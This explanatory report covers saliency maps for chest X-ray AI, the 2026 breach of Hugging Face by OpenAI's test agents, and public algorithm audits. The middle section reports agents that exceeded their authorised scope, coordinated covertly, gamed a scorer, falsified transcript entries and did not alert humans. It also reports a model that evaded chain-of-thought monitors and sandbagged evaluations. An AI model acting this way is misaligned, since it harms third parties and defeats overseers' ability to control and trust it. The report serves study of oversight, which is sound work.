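Software that searches X-rays for disease often adds a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its result. Researchers call this a saliency map. It is a feature attribution like those of SHAP and LIME, except that the inputs are pixels or small regions of an image. A doctor can look at the map before she makes her decision, unlike a customer refused credit, who gets an explanation afterwards. If the software bases a diagnosis of pneumonia on something irrelevant, the doctor might notice this on the map and overrule the software. Developers have used these maps to find irrelevant cues, but there is little evidence that clinicians do.

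### From pixels to a heat map

A neural network takes an X-ray as a grid of brightness values and converts it into a score for pneumonia. The simplest saliency map shows how much that score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. If raising a pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the pixel's gradient is 0.03/0.01 = 3. The computer can find all the gradients in a single pass back through the network, and it draws the pixels with the largest gradients in the brightest colours. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used such maps to highlight the areas of a photograph that mattered for recognising an object.

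A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, so it can miss the reason for a score. Suppose the score is twice the density of a shadow on the lung, up to a maximum of 10. At a density of 8, the score is at its maximum and a slightly denser shadow would make no difference. The gradient is therefore zero and the map doesn't highlight the shadow, although the score would be 0 without it. The integrated gradients method avoids this by averaging the gradient over every density from 0 to 8. The gradient is 2 up to a density of 5 and 0 after that, so the average is 10/8 = 1.25. Multiplying this by the density of 8 attributes all 10 points to the shadow.

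Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced a method that works with regions instead of single pixels. It applies to convolutional neural networks, which look for patterns in small patches of an image. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces many coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records how strongly one pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM then takes four steps:

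1. The computer calculates how much the pneumonia score would change with each cell of each feature map.
2. It averages these gradients over each feature map. The average is that map's weight, which is positive if the pattern tends to raise the score.
3. It multiplies each feature map by its weight and adds the results.
4. It sets negative totals to zero, stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image in colour.

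In symbols, with y for the score, Aₖ for feature map k and Z for the number of cells:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ  L = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

The first sum runs over the cells of one feature map, and the second runs over all the feature maps. An invented example network has only two feature maps of four cells each. One map responds to hazy texture and has a weight of 0.5, and the other responds to clear lung and has a weight of −0.25.

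| Part of the image | Hazy texture | Clear lung | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top right of this heat map would be brightest. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and nobody has labelled the patterns they respond to.

### What a bright region means

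A bright region on a Grad-CAM map shows where the network found patterns that raised the score, but the disease may not be there, and a doctor cannot tell from the map which pattern the network found. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made this objection in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). If the area beside the heart is bright, the network may have responded to fluid in the lung, the outline of the heart or a texture the X-ray machine produced. A doctor who expects pneumonia will probably assume it was the fluid.

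The colours can also mislead, because programs usually scale them to the highest value in each map. A patient with a 5 per cent score can therefore have as red a spot as one with a 95 per cent score. Grad-CAM also discards evidence against the diagnosis when it sets negative totals to zero. Some diagnoses depend on something missing, which is hard to show as a bright spot. For example, radiologists recognise a collapsed lung partly by the lack of normal lung pattern near the chest wall.

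The maps are also coarse. The networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe have grids of 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, each cell is about 143 pixels wide, which may be much wider than a small tumour.

### Maps of a scrambled network

If a heat map explains what a network has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared each new map with the original. Then they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised its training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

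Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failing methods stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and needs no training.

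Integrated gradients gave a less clear result. The shape of a bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised many of the network's layers. But when they counted whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily accept one from a network whose learned weights had been replaced with random values.

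A method can pass these tests and still be wrong. One that put the bright spot in a random place whenever the network changed would pass easily. Failing may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. When it used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well. Perhaps a picture of a single object has little for any map to highlight except that object's outline.

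The most direct evidence for chest X-rays comes from *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), which repeated both randomisations on a public pneumonia dataset. Grad-CAM was more sensitive to them than the other popular methods, which is a reason to prefer it, but a hospital would still have to check the maps of its own model.

### Comparison with radiologists' outlines

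Another test checks whether the maps highlight the same areas that a radiologist marks. Researchers ran this test on seven saliency methods, using 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients in the public CheXpert collection. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and three others marked the same images independently to provide a human benchmark.

The researchers used two measures. The first divides the area that the radiologist's outline and the heat map's outline share by the total area they cover. If the radiologist marks 100 pixels, the heat map marks 300 and they share 80, the result is 80/(100 + 300 − 80) = 0.25. The second, the hit rate, is more lenient because it counts only how often the hottest point of the map lies inside the radiologist's outline.

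Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven but worse than the human benchmark. Its overlap was 24.0 per cent lower on average (95% confidence interval 18.2 to 29.6), and its hit rate was 29.4 per cent lower (23.1 to 35.5). It did worst on small or irregular findings. Its overlap was 76 per cent lower for lung lesions, but higher than the radiologists' for two larger findings, consolidation and atelectasis.

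An accurate model can still have poor heat maps. The network recognised pacemakers, tubes and other devices with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's hottest point fell on the device in only 35.5 per cent of cases. A doctor who rejected every result with a misplaced map would therefore reject many correct ones. When the map missed the device, either the network was using another part of the image, such as signs of illness in patients who tend to have tubes, or the map failed to show what the network was using. The comparison cannot show which, because the radiologists marked where the device was, not what the network had used.

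Developers can avoid this ambiguity by building the map into the model. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores patches of the X-ray separately and combines the scores, so its map shows the actual calculation. On ten findings from the same collection, the network had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network. This fits Cynthia Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, although she was writing mainly about data in tables.

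### False cues in COVID-19 detectors

The best evidence for heat maps comes from debugging. In 2020 several research groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built similar networks to find out what such networks relied on. As in the earlier work, the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the roughly 112,000 negative ones came from a single US hospital. A network could therefore score well by recognising where an image came from.

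The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. The heat maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters marking the left or right side of the body, which had a different style in each source. The maps also highlighted the edges of the picture and arrows drawn on the published images.

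DeGrave and colleagues then tested the suspicion by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose or fell accordingly, and they changed significantly more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbones to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

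They also trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. Each altered image is a visual counterfactual explanation. The lungs became cloudier or clearer, so a network can learn genuine signs of the disease from this data, but the letters and borders on the images often changed too.

The heat maps were useful here because the researchers could compare many of them, knew where the images came from and could alter an image and run the network again. A doctor with one patient can do none of this. Even developers can miss a cue that has no specific location in the image. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, including X-rays from new hospitals. If more men than women in the data had COVID-19, a network could use sex as a cue, and the heat map would not show this as a single bright spot.

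### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice such faults in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions without them.

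Without the model, 73.0 per cent of their diagnoses were correct. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be a small harm or a moderate benefit. Even with a 7.2-point benefit, the clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than with no model.

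One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heat maps showed the bias. They highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67 per cent of the participants had not known that a model could be systematically biased, so many may not have realised that a highlighted collarbone was a sign of bias.

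The experiment has limits. Few clinicians would encounter a model that is biased in half of their cases, and the participants were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a heat map that highlighted bone. They were also judging written cases, so their mistakes could not harm patients.

### Boxes, typical images and written reasons

Another US experiment, in 2022, did include radiologists and compared two kinds of explanation. The 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. The advice was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Some participants saw a box around the suspicious area (a local explanation), while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison (a global explanation).

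| Advice | Correct diagnoses with a box | Correct diagnoses with a typical image | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% | 7.5 (about 4 to 11) |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | −2.5 (about −11 to 6) |

The intervals are rough calculations from the numbers of correct answers and do not account for each physician having read several X-rays. In the researchers' own analysis, the difference was significant only for correct advice. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw a box, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers interpreted this as a kind of trust without checking, which saves time if the system is good but is dangerous otherwise. All participants saw some explanation, so the results cannot show whether either kind was better than none. Three radiologists, rather than a model, produced the boxes, and real heat maps are often less precise.

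Explanations have done better in some tasks. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of diseased and healthy images classified correctly, was 83.8 per cent with explanations and 79.1 per cent with only the AI's result, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups correctly classified 90.4 per cent of the diseased images, so the gain must have come from the healthy ones, where accuracy would have risen from about 68 to 77 per cent. The explanations apparently helped radiologists dismiss false alarms, but not find lesions they would otherwise have missed.

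The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5 per cent when they also saw a saliency map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. In another, 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM explanations highly for clarity and trust. But a survey cannot show whether the explanations would improve their decisions, and high trust could lead clinicians to accept a wrong prediction.

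These results may differ because of what the reader has to check. A radiologist can look at a bright spot and decide whether there is a lesion, but it is harder for her to find a fault in how the model gets from the image to the diagnosis. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports a similar pattern in interviews about software that determines how far a cancer has spread. One kind of explanation let users verify individual lesions but not how the system assigned a stage.

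Jabbour and colleagues suggested that text might work better than pictures. Unlike a heat map, a language model can name a feature for a doctor to look for, as in "the haze in the right lower lung suggests pneumonia". But a written reason may be less faithful than a heat map to how the model reached its diagnosis. The biased model's heat maps revealed that it relied on bones, whereas a language model trained on thousands of radiology reports could mention haze even if it had relied on something else. A doctor who checked might then find something that resembled haze and not learn the real basis for the diagnosis.

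Good explanations may also make people trust a system more than it deserves. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, a paper on conversational AI for medical diagnosis, cites research suggesting that well-designed explanations can partly make up for the trust a system loses by being unreliable. The system's vendor might welcome this effect, but it is a hazard for a hospital, because doctors should trust an unreliable system less.

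### What Article 14 expects of overseers

The AI Act's Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. X-ray software that needs an outside assessment as a medical device would be high-risk, with the duties due to apply from August 2028. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to detect anomalies
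- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of any interpretation tools available
- disregard or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

A heat map could count as an interpretation tool, but the experiment with the biased model suggests that providing one is not enough. The clinicians had the maps and could ignore the predictions, but their accuracy still fell by about nine points. Awareness is easier to improve, because a hospital can tell its staff that a model may be biased, but a warned clinician may not recognise when that bias affects a prediction for a particular patient.

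Article 14 does not specify how a provider should prove that oversight is effective. One way is to mix known errors into a set of test cases and count how many the overseers correct. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a stricter version for software that recommends insulin doses. In ten cases, the researchers kept the recommended dose but shuffled the reasons for it, without telling the doctors. If doctors follow advice with nonsensical reasons as readily as advice with correct ones, the reasons are not helping them judge the advice.

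A hospital can also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the software's. The log then shows when a doctor changed her mind, which is more informative than a record that she confirmed the result. But this takes time, and it does not work if the software sets the order in which doctors read X-rays.

### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that doctors should rely on validation instead of explanations when making decisions about individual patients. They pointed out that doctors prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how the medicines work, because trials have shown them to be safe and effective. But they accepted that explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

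DeGrave and colleagues went further and called explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. They warned that tests at new hospitals can miss a model's reliance on a false cue if the cue is also present there. For example, many hospitals X-ray sick patients lying in bed, so a model that recognises the position may do well at all of them without recognising the disease.

The two approaches can work together, as with the model that suspects pneumonia in everyone over 80. Suppose a hospital tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are over 80, and 30 of those 100 have pneumonia. If the model is right about all the younger patients, it is right about 930 people, or 93 per cent, but it is right about only 30 per cent of the older patients. A table of results by age would expose the fault, but somebody has to think of making one. A developer who saw bones highlighted on one heat map after another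 would have good reason to do so.

The clinician at the bedside needs the result of that check more than she needs the map. If she is told that the model was wrong in 70 of 100 patients over 80, she knows to be wary of its output for the next patient of that age. Participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had to infer this problem from a heat map that highlighted the collarbone. A map still seems worth showing where she can verify the highlighted spot herself, as with lung lesions, provided the hospital has tested whether its staff read X-rays better with it.

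## Records and stated reasoning of AI agents in the Hugging Face breach

Doctors can overrule X-ray software because it only gives advice, but an AI agent, a language model that acts through tools, may send an email or make a payment before anyone checks. People who oversee agents therefore depend on records of each step and on the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out as they work. In July 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents left an unusually full record, but OpenAI took nine days to connect them with the attack.

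### What an agent's trace contains

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives developers common names for recording these steps. A span records one step, with its start time, its end time and a link to any larger step that contains it. A run of the agent is one span, the model calls and tool calls inside it are others, and the linked spans together make up a trace.

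The following invented trace comes from a bank's customer-service agent. A customer has complained that the bank charged her twice for the same overdraft.

| Span | Inside | Start | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | | 10:15:02 | Conversation 5512, agent "fees" |
| 2. Model call | 1 | 10:15:02 | Model requests a list of recent fees |
| 3. Tool call | 1 | 10:15:04 | Result: two overdraft fees of $35 |
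| 4. Model call | 1 | 10:15:05 | Model requests a refund of $35 |
| 5. Tool call | 1 | 10:15:08 | Result: refund made |
| 6. Model call | 1 | 10:15:09 | Model writes a reply to the customer |

A supervisor can see from the trace that the agent looked up the fees before it refunded one, but not whether the refund was right, because the customer may have been overdrawn on two separate days and owed both fees. The trace also doesn't show why the model requested the refund. The bank has left out the text of the prompts, perhaps to protect personal data, so the supervisor can't check whether the agent's instructions required it to consult the refund policy first. If they did, the agent skipped that step, but the trace doesn't record the omission, so she would have to know to look for it.

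The bank could also store the prompts and the chain of thought. US guidance on model monitoring excludes agents, so the bank largely decides for itself whether to do so. OpenTelemetry's conventions, the common format for such records, still had the status "Development" in a copy from April 2026, so two suppliers' agents may label the same step differently.

Traces are harder to assemble when several agents work together. Honeycomb tells its customers to put a conversation identifier on every span so that engineers can group the steps of all the agents involved. This works if the agents communicate through channels that someone has arranged to record, but OpenAI's agents used a channel that nobody had intended for communication.

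### Warnings before the breach

Two accounts of the breach appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Many agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

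About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on its production systems and copied private code and data. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

People at OpenAI had noticed parts of this behaviour weeks earlier.

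| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders, after an automatic alert | Network scanning, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's responders, after an outage | Signs that someone had taken control of the shared service | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
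| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder in its systems | It cut off access and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders, after an automatic alert | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | They began stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face | A link between the two investigations | OpenAI contained the agents and disclosed its role the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the early signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. The alert of 27 June is the most instructive because the monitoring worked. Responders found the cause and knew about the message board two weeks before the attack, but they had no rule requiring them to stop the test. Practitioners at the NIST workshops had complained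 of the same problem. OpenAI also says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI reports no alerts from the three days of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI staff connected the two incidents by comparing records. The staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. A second organisation's records supplied evidence that the first could not have produced alone, as with Uber's data and Volvo's control modules after the Tempe crash.

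### Reconstruction from 1,300 transcripts

METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

The transcripts did not give a time for each step, as even the short bank trace does. OpenAI could give only approximate start and end times for each transcript, so METR estimated the times in between and checked its method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The team needed these estimates to put the steps of hundreds of agents in order.

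METR also tested whether the records were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' virtual computers had reset and erased recent entries, so METR estimated that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of the activity itself. OpenAI had first provided a much smaller set of about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It supplied the larger set after METR pointed out the limits of its data.

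Some transcript entries were false. Many agents' reasoning text mentioned that an automatic scorer might read the transcripts, and at least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts. In 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, METR found signs that an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran. In one case the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, though it could not rule out subtler ones. Hash-chaining would not have detected these entries, because they were already false when they were recorded.

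OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to check it.

The text was far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, using roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes that METR sometimes took a long time to notice. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary METR received did not make clear that this was deceptive. The analysis also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception. Using another developer's model would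 have made the analysis more independent, although OpenAI might have been reluctant to send its transcripts to a competitor.

### Evidence about motive

METR writes about the agents' beliefs and motives. These words can mean only that a model's text and actions fit together as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it has an inner life.

METR concluded from the agents' messages and chains of thought that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as wanting the answers to their test, and Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for answers in Hugging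 Face's datasets.

METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could apparently have submitted their codes and passed. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble explaining why they broke into another company for help with a problem they had already solved. The reasoning text showed that they mistakenly believed the check was on, which would explain the break-in.

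The numbers are less certain than the general picture. METR had an AI agent label the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason found in the agent's text | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
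| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also finds the first two reasons hard to separate, because an agent might want records of earlier attempts either to copy a solution or to see how the scorer had treated it. OpenAI's and METR's accounts may therefore both be partly right.

The evidence that agents recognised the attack as off limits is more direct. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but this was rare. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

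A stated reason is more convincing when it fits what the agent did next. For example, one agent wrote in its chain of thought that it had found working credentials and needed to report them at once, and then posted them on the board. METR could compare private reasoning, public messages and actions for many of the agents, but Hugging Face could not see the reasoning. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the intrusion, still concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune. His conclusion agrees with METR's account but is much less specific.

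METR could not establish why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, or what they would have done with more time. The agreed scope did not cover how training had led to the behaviour. METR also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, so it could not carry out the most useful test of motive. That test would be to tell new agents that nobody checks how they obtain their answers and see whether they still attack. METR had only the text to study, whereas the researchers who studied COVID-19 detectors could run such tests on their networks.

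### Monitoring the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model reads an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works, and alerts a person if it finds signs of cheating, deception or sabotage. Before the breach, OpenAI used this monitoring mainly for agents that wrote code for its staff, and less for research tests such as ExploitGym. It is now extending the monitoring to all work in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning finding. Staff are then expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

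OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is the company's own estimate, made when it already knew what to look for. The rule about pausing may matter more than the monitor, since the responders on 27 June had an alert but let the test continue.

False alarms could weaken that rule. Suppose a bank's agents handle 100,000 conversations a month and break the bank's rules in 20 of them. A monitor that catches 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest would raise about 516 alarms, of which about 3 per cent would be correct. So many false alarms could cause alert fatigue, as with the sepsis alerts.

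A more basic doubt is whether the chain of thought contains the real reasons for what a model does. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

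Developers have since replaced both models. The test was also hard for monitoring in one respect, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down. An attack that lasts for days, however, requires planning, and a model may need to write out its plans to carry them out. The agents in the breach wrote openly about their cheating. But investigators who search reasoning text for signs of misconduct will mostly find the agents that wrote about it, so the breach cannot be used to estimate how often agents leave misconduct out of their reasoning.

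A chain of thought doesn't have to be fully faithful to be useful to a monitor. Suppose the bank's agent refunds a fee because the customer threatened to complain, but its chain of thought contains only "policy doesn't allow this, refund anyway". The text omits the real reason but is enough for a monitor to flag the refund. Researchers use the term monitorability for the extent to which someone can detect misbehaviour from what a model writes.

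Monitorability can decline from one model to the next. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper calling chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". For example, a developer who penalises a model for writing suspicious thoughts may teach it to stop writing them without changing what it does. METR says OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought.

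OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that this leading model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning.

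OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. But Astra's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability in OpenAI's standard evaluations, which include conditions without that instruction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as calling the decrease "substantial".

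The second point is hard to verify for the same reason. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended on the chain of thought, some of this difference could be because Astra wrote less that a monitor would flag. Checking only the agents' actions, such as which files they opened, would help show how much of the difference came from better behaviour.

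OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers, and it says the results show the need for methods that look beyond the chain of thought. One such method reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Developers collect examples of, for instance, honest and deceptive answers and train a small program to tell them apart from the activations. The program can raise an alarm even if the model writes nothing suspicious. But it may learn to detect something that merely accompanies deception in the examples, much as the COVID-19 detectors learned the lettering on X-rays. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which a bank that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

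### What regulators can demand

The AI Act's logging duty would hardly have applied to the agents in the breach, even if it had been in force, because it covers high-risk systems and not a developer's internal tests. Separate rules apply to providers of general-purpose models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, providers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

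The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the breach. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request information and documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Access to the model could be especially useful after an incident, because the Commission could run the kind of experiment that METR could not.

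The Commission soon used the first of these powers. On 26 August, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models. The requests were its first regulatory move under the Act and followed several hacking incidents involving AI models. Nemko Digital points out that a request for information is not a finding that a company broke the rules.

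It is less clear how far these powers cover a developer's internal work. The rules are aimed at models that companies place on the market, and OpenAI never released the model behind most of the attack, so it could argue that the European Commission has no claim to that model's records. The argument would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on the market and took part in the attack. The Commission also called its regulatory thinking about agents "only preliminary" in a text from April 2026.

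METR's investigation, by contrast, depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI chose which dates it covered and agreed to seven questions, which left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the warnings. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the chains of thought to thirty. METR says that, apart from exceptions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the credits, but it admits that it made some decisions about wording and redactions partly out of concern that companies might stop inviting outside researchers.

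A LessWrong forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", by law if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also relied on Uber to interpret the company's data, but Uber could not decide which questions the board asked or delete passages from its report. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

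Some US state laws will require audits of developers, but a developer still mostly decides whether outsiders may read its agents' transcripts, and it also decides how much there is to read. None of the EU duties described above expressly requires a company to keep its test agents' chains of thought, or sets a minimum for how much a monitor must be able to learn from them. OpenAI calls preserving monitors' ability to learn from chains of thought a core goal of its research, but it released Astra with less of this ability than the previous model allowed.

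## What public auditors ask for and find

METR needed permission to read OpenAI's transcripts, but a national audit office can examine its own government's systems without permission. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that six of the nine algorithms it examined failed to meet basic requirements (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). New York City instead requires employers to hire independent auditors for their recruitment software, but these auditors have to measure little more than how often the software favours one group over another.

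### The Dutch criteria

The Dutch government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up with many public bodies and presented it in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The list covers governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT management, with ethical questions running through all four. The Court, whose Dutch name is Algemene Rekenkamer, reprinted the list in its full report on the nine algorithms, *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022). Among other things, an auditor asks:

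- Does the organisation regularly monitor the algorithm's availability, performance and compliance with current law?
- Does it keep logs of how the algorithm works and make them accessible?
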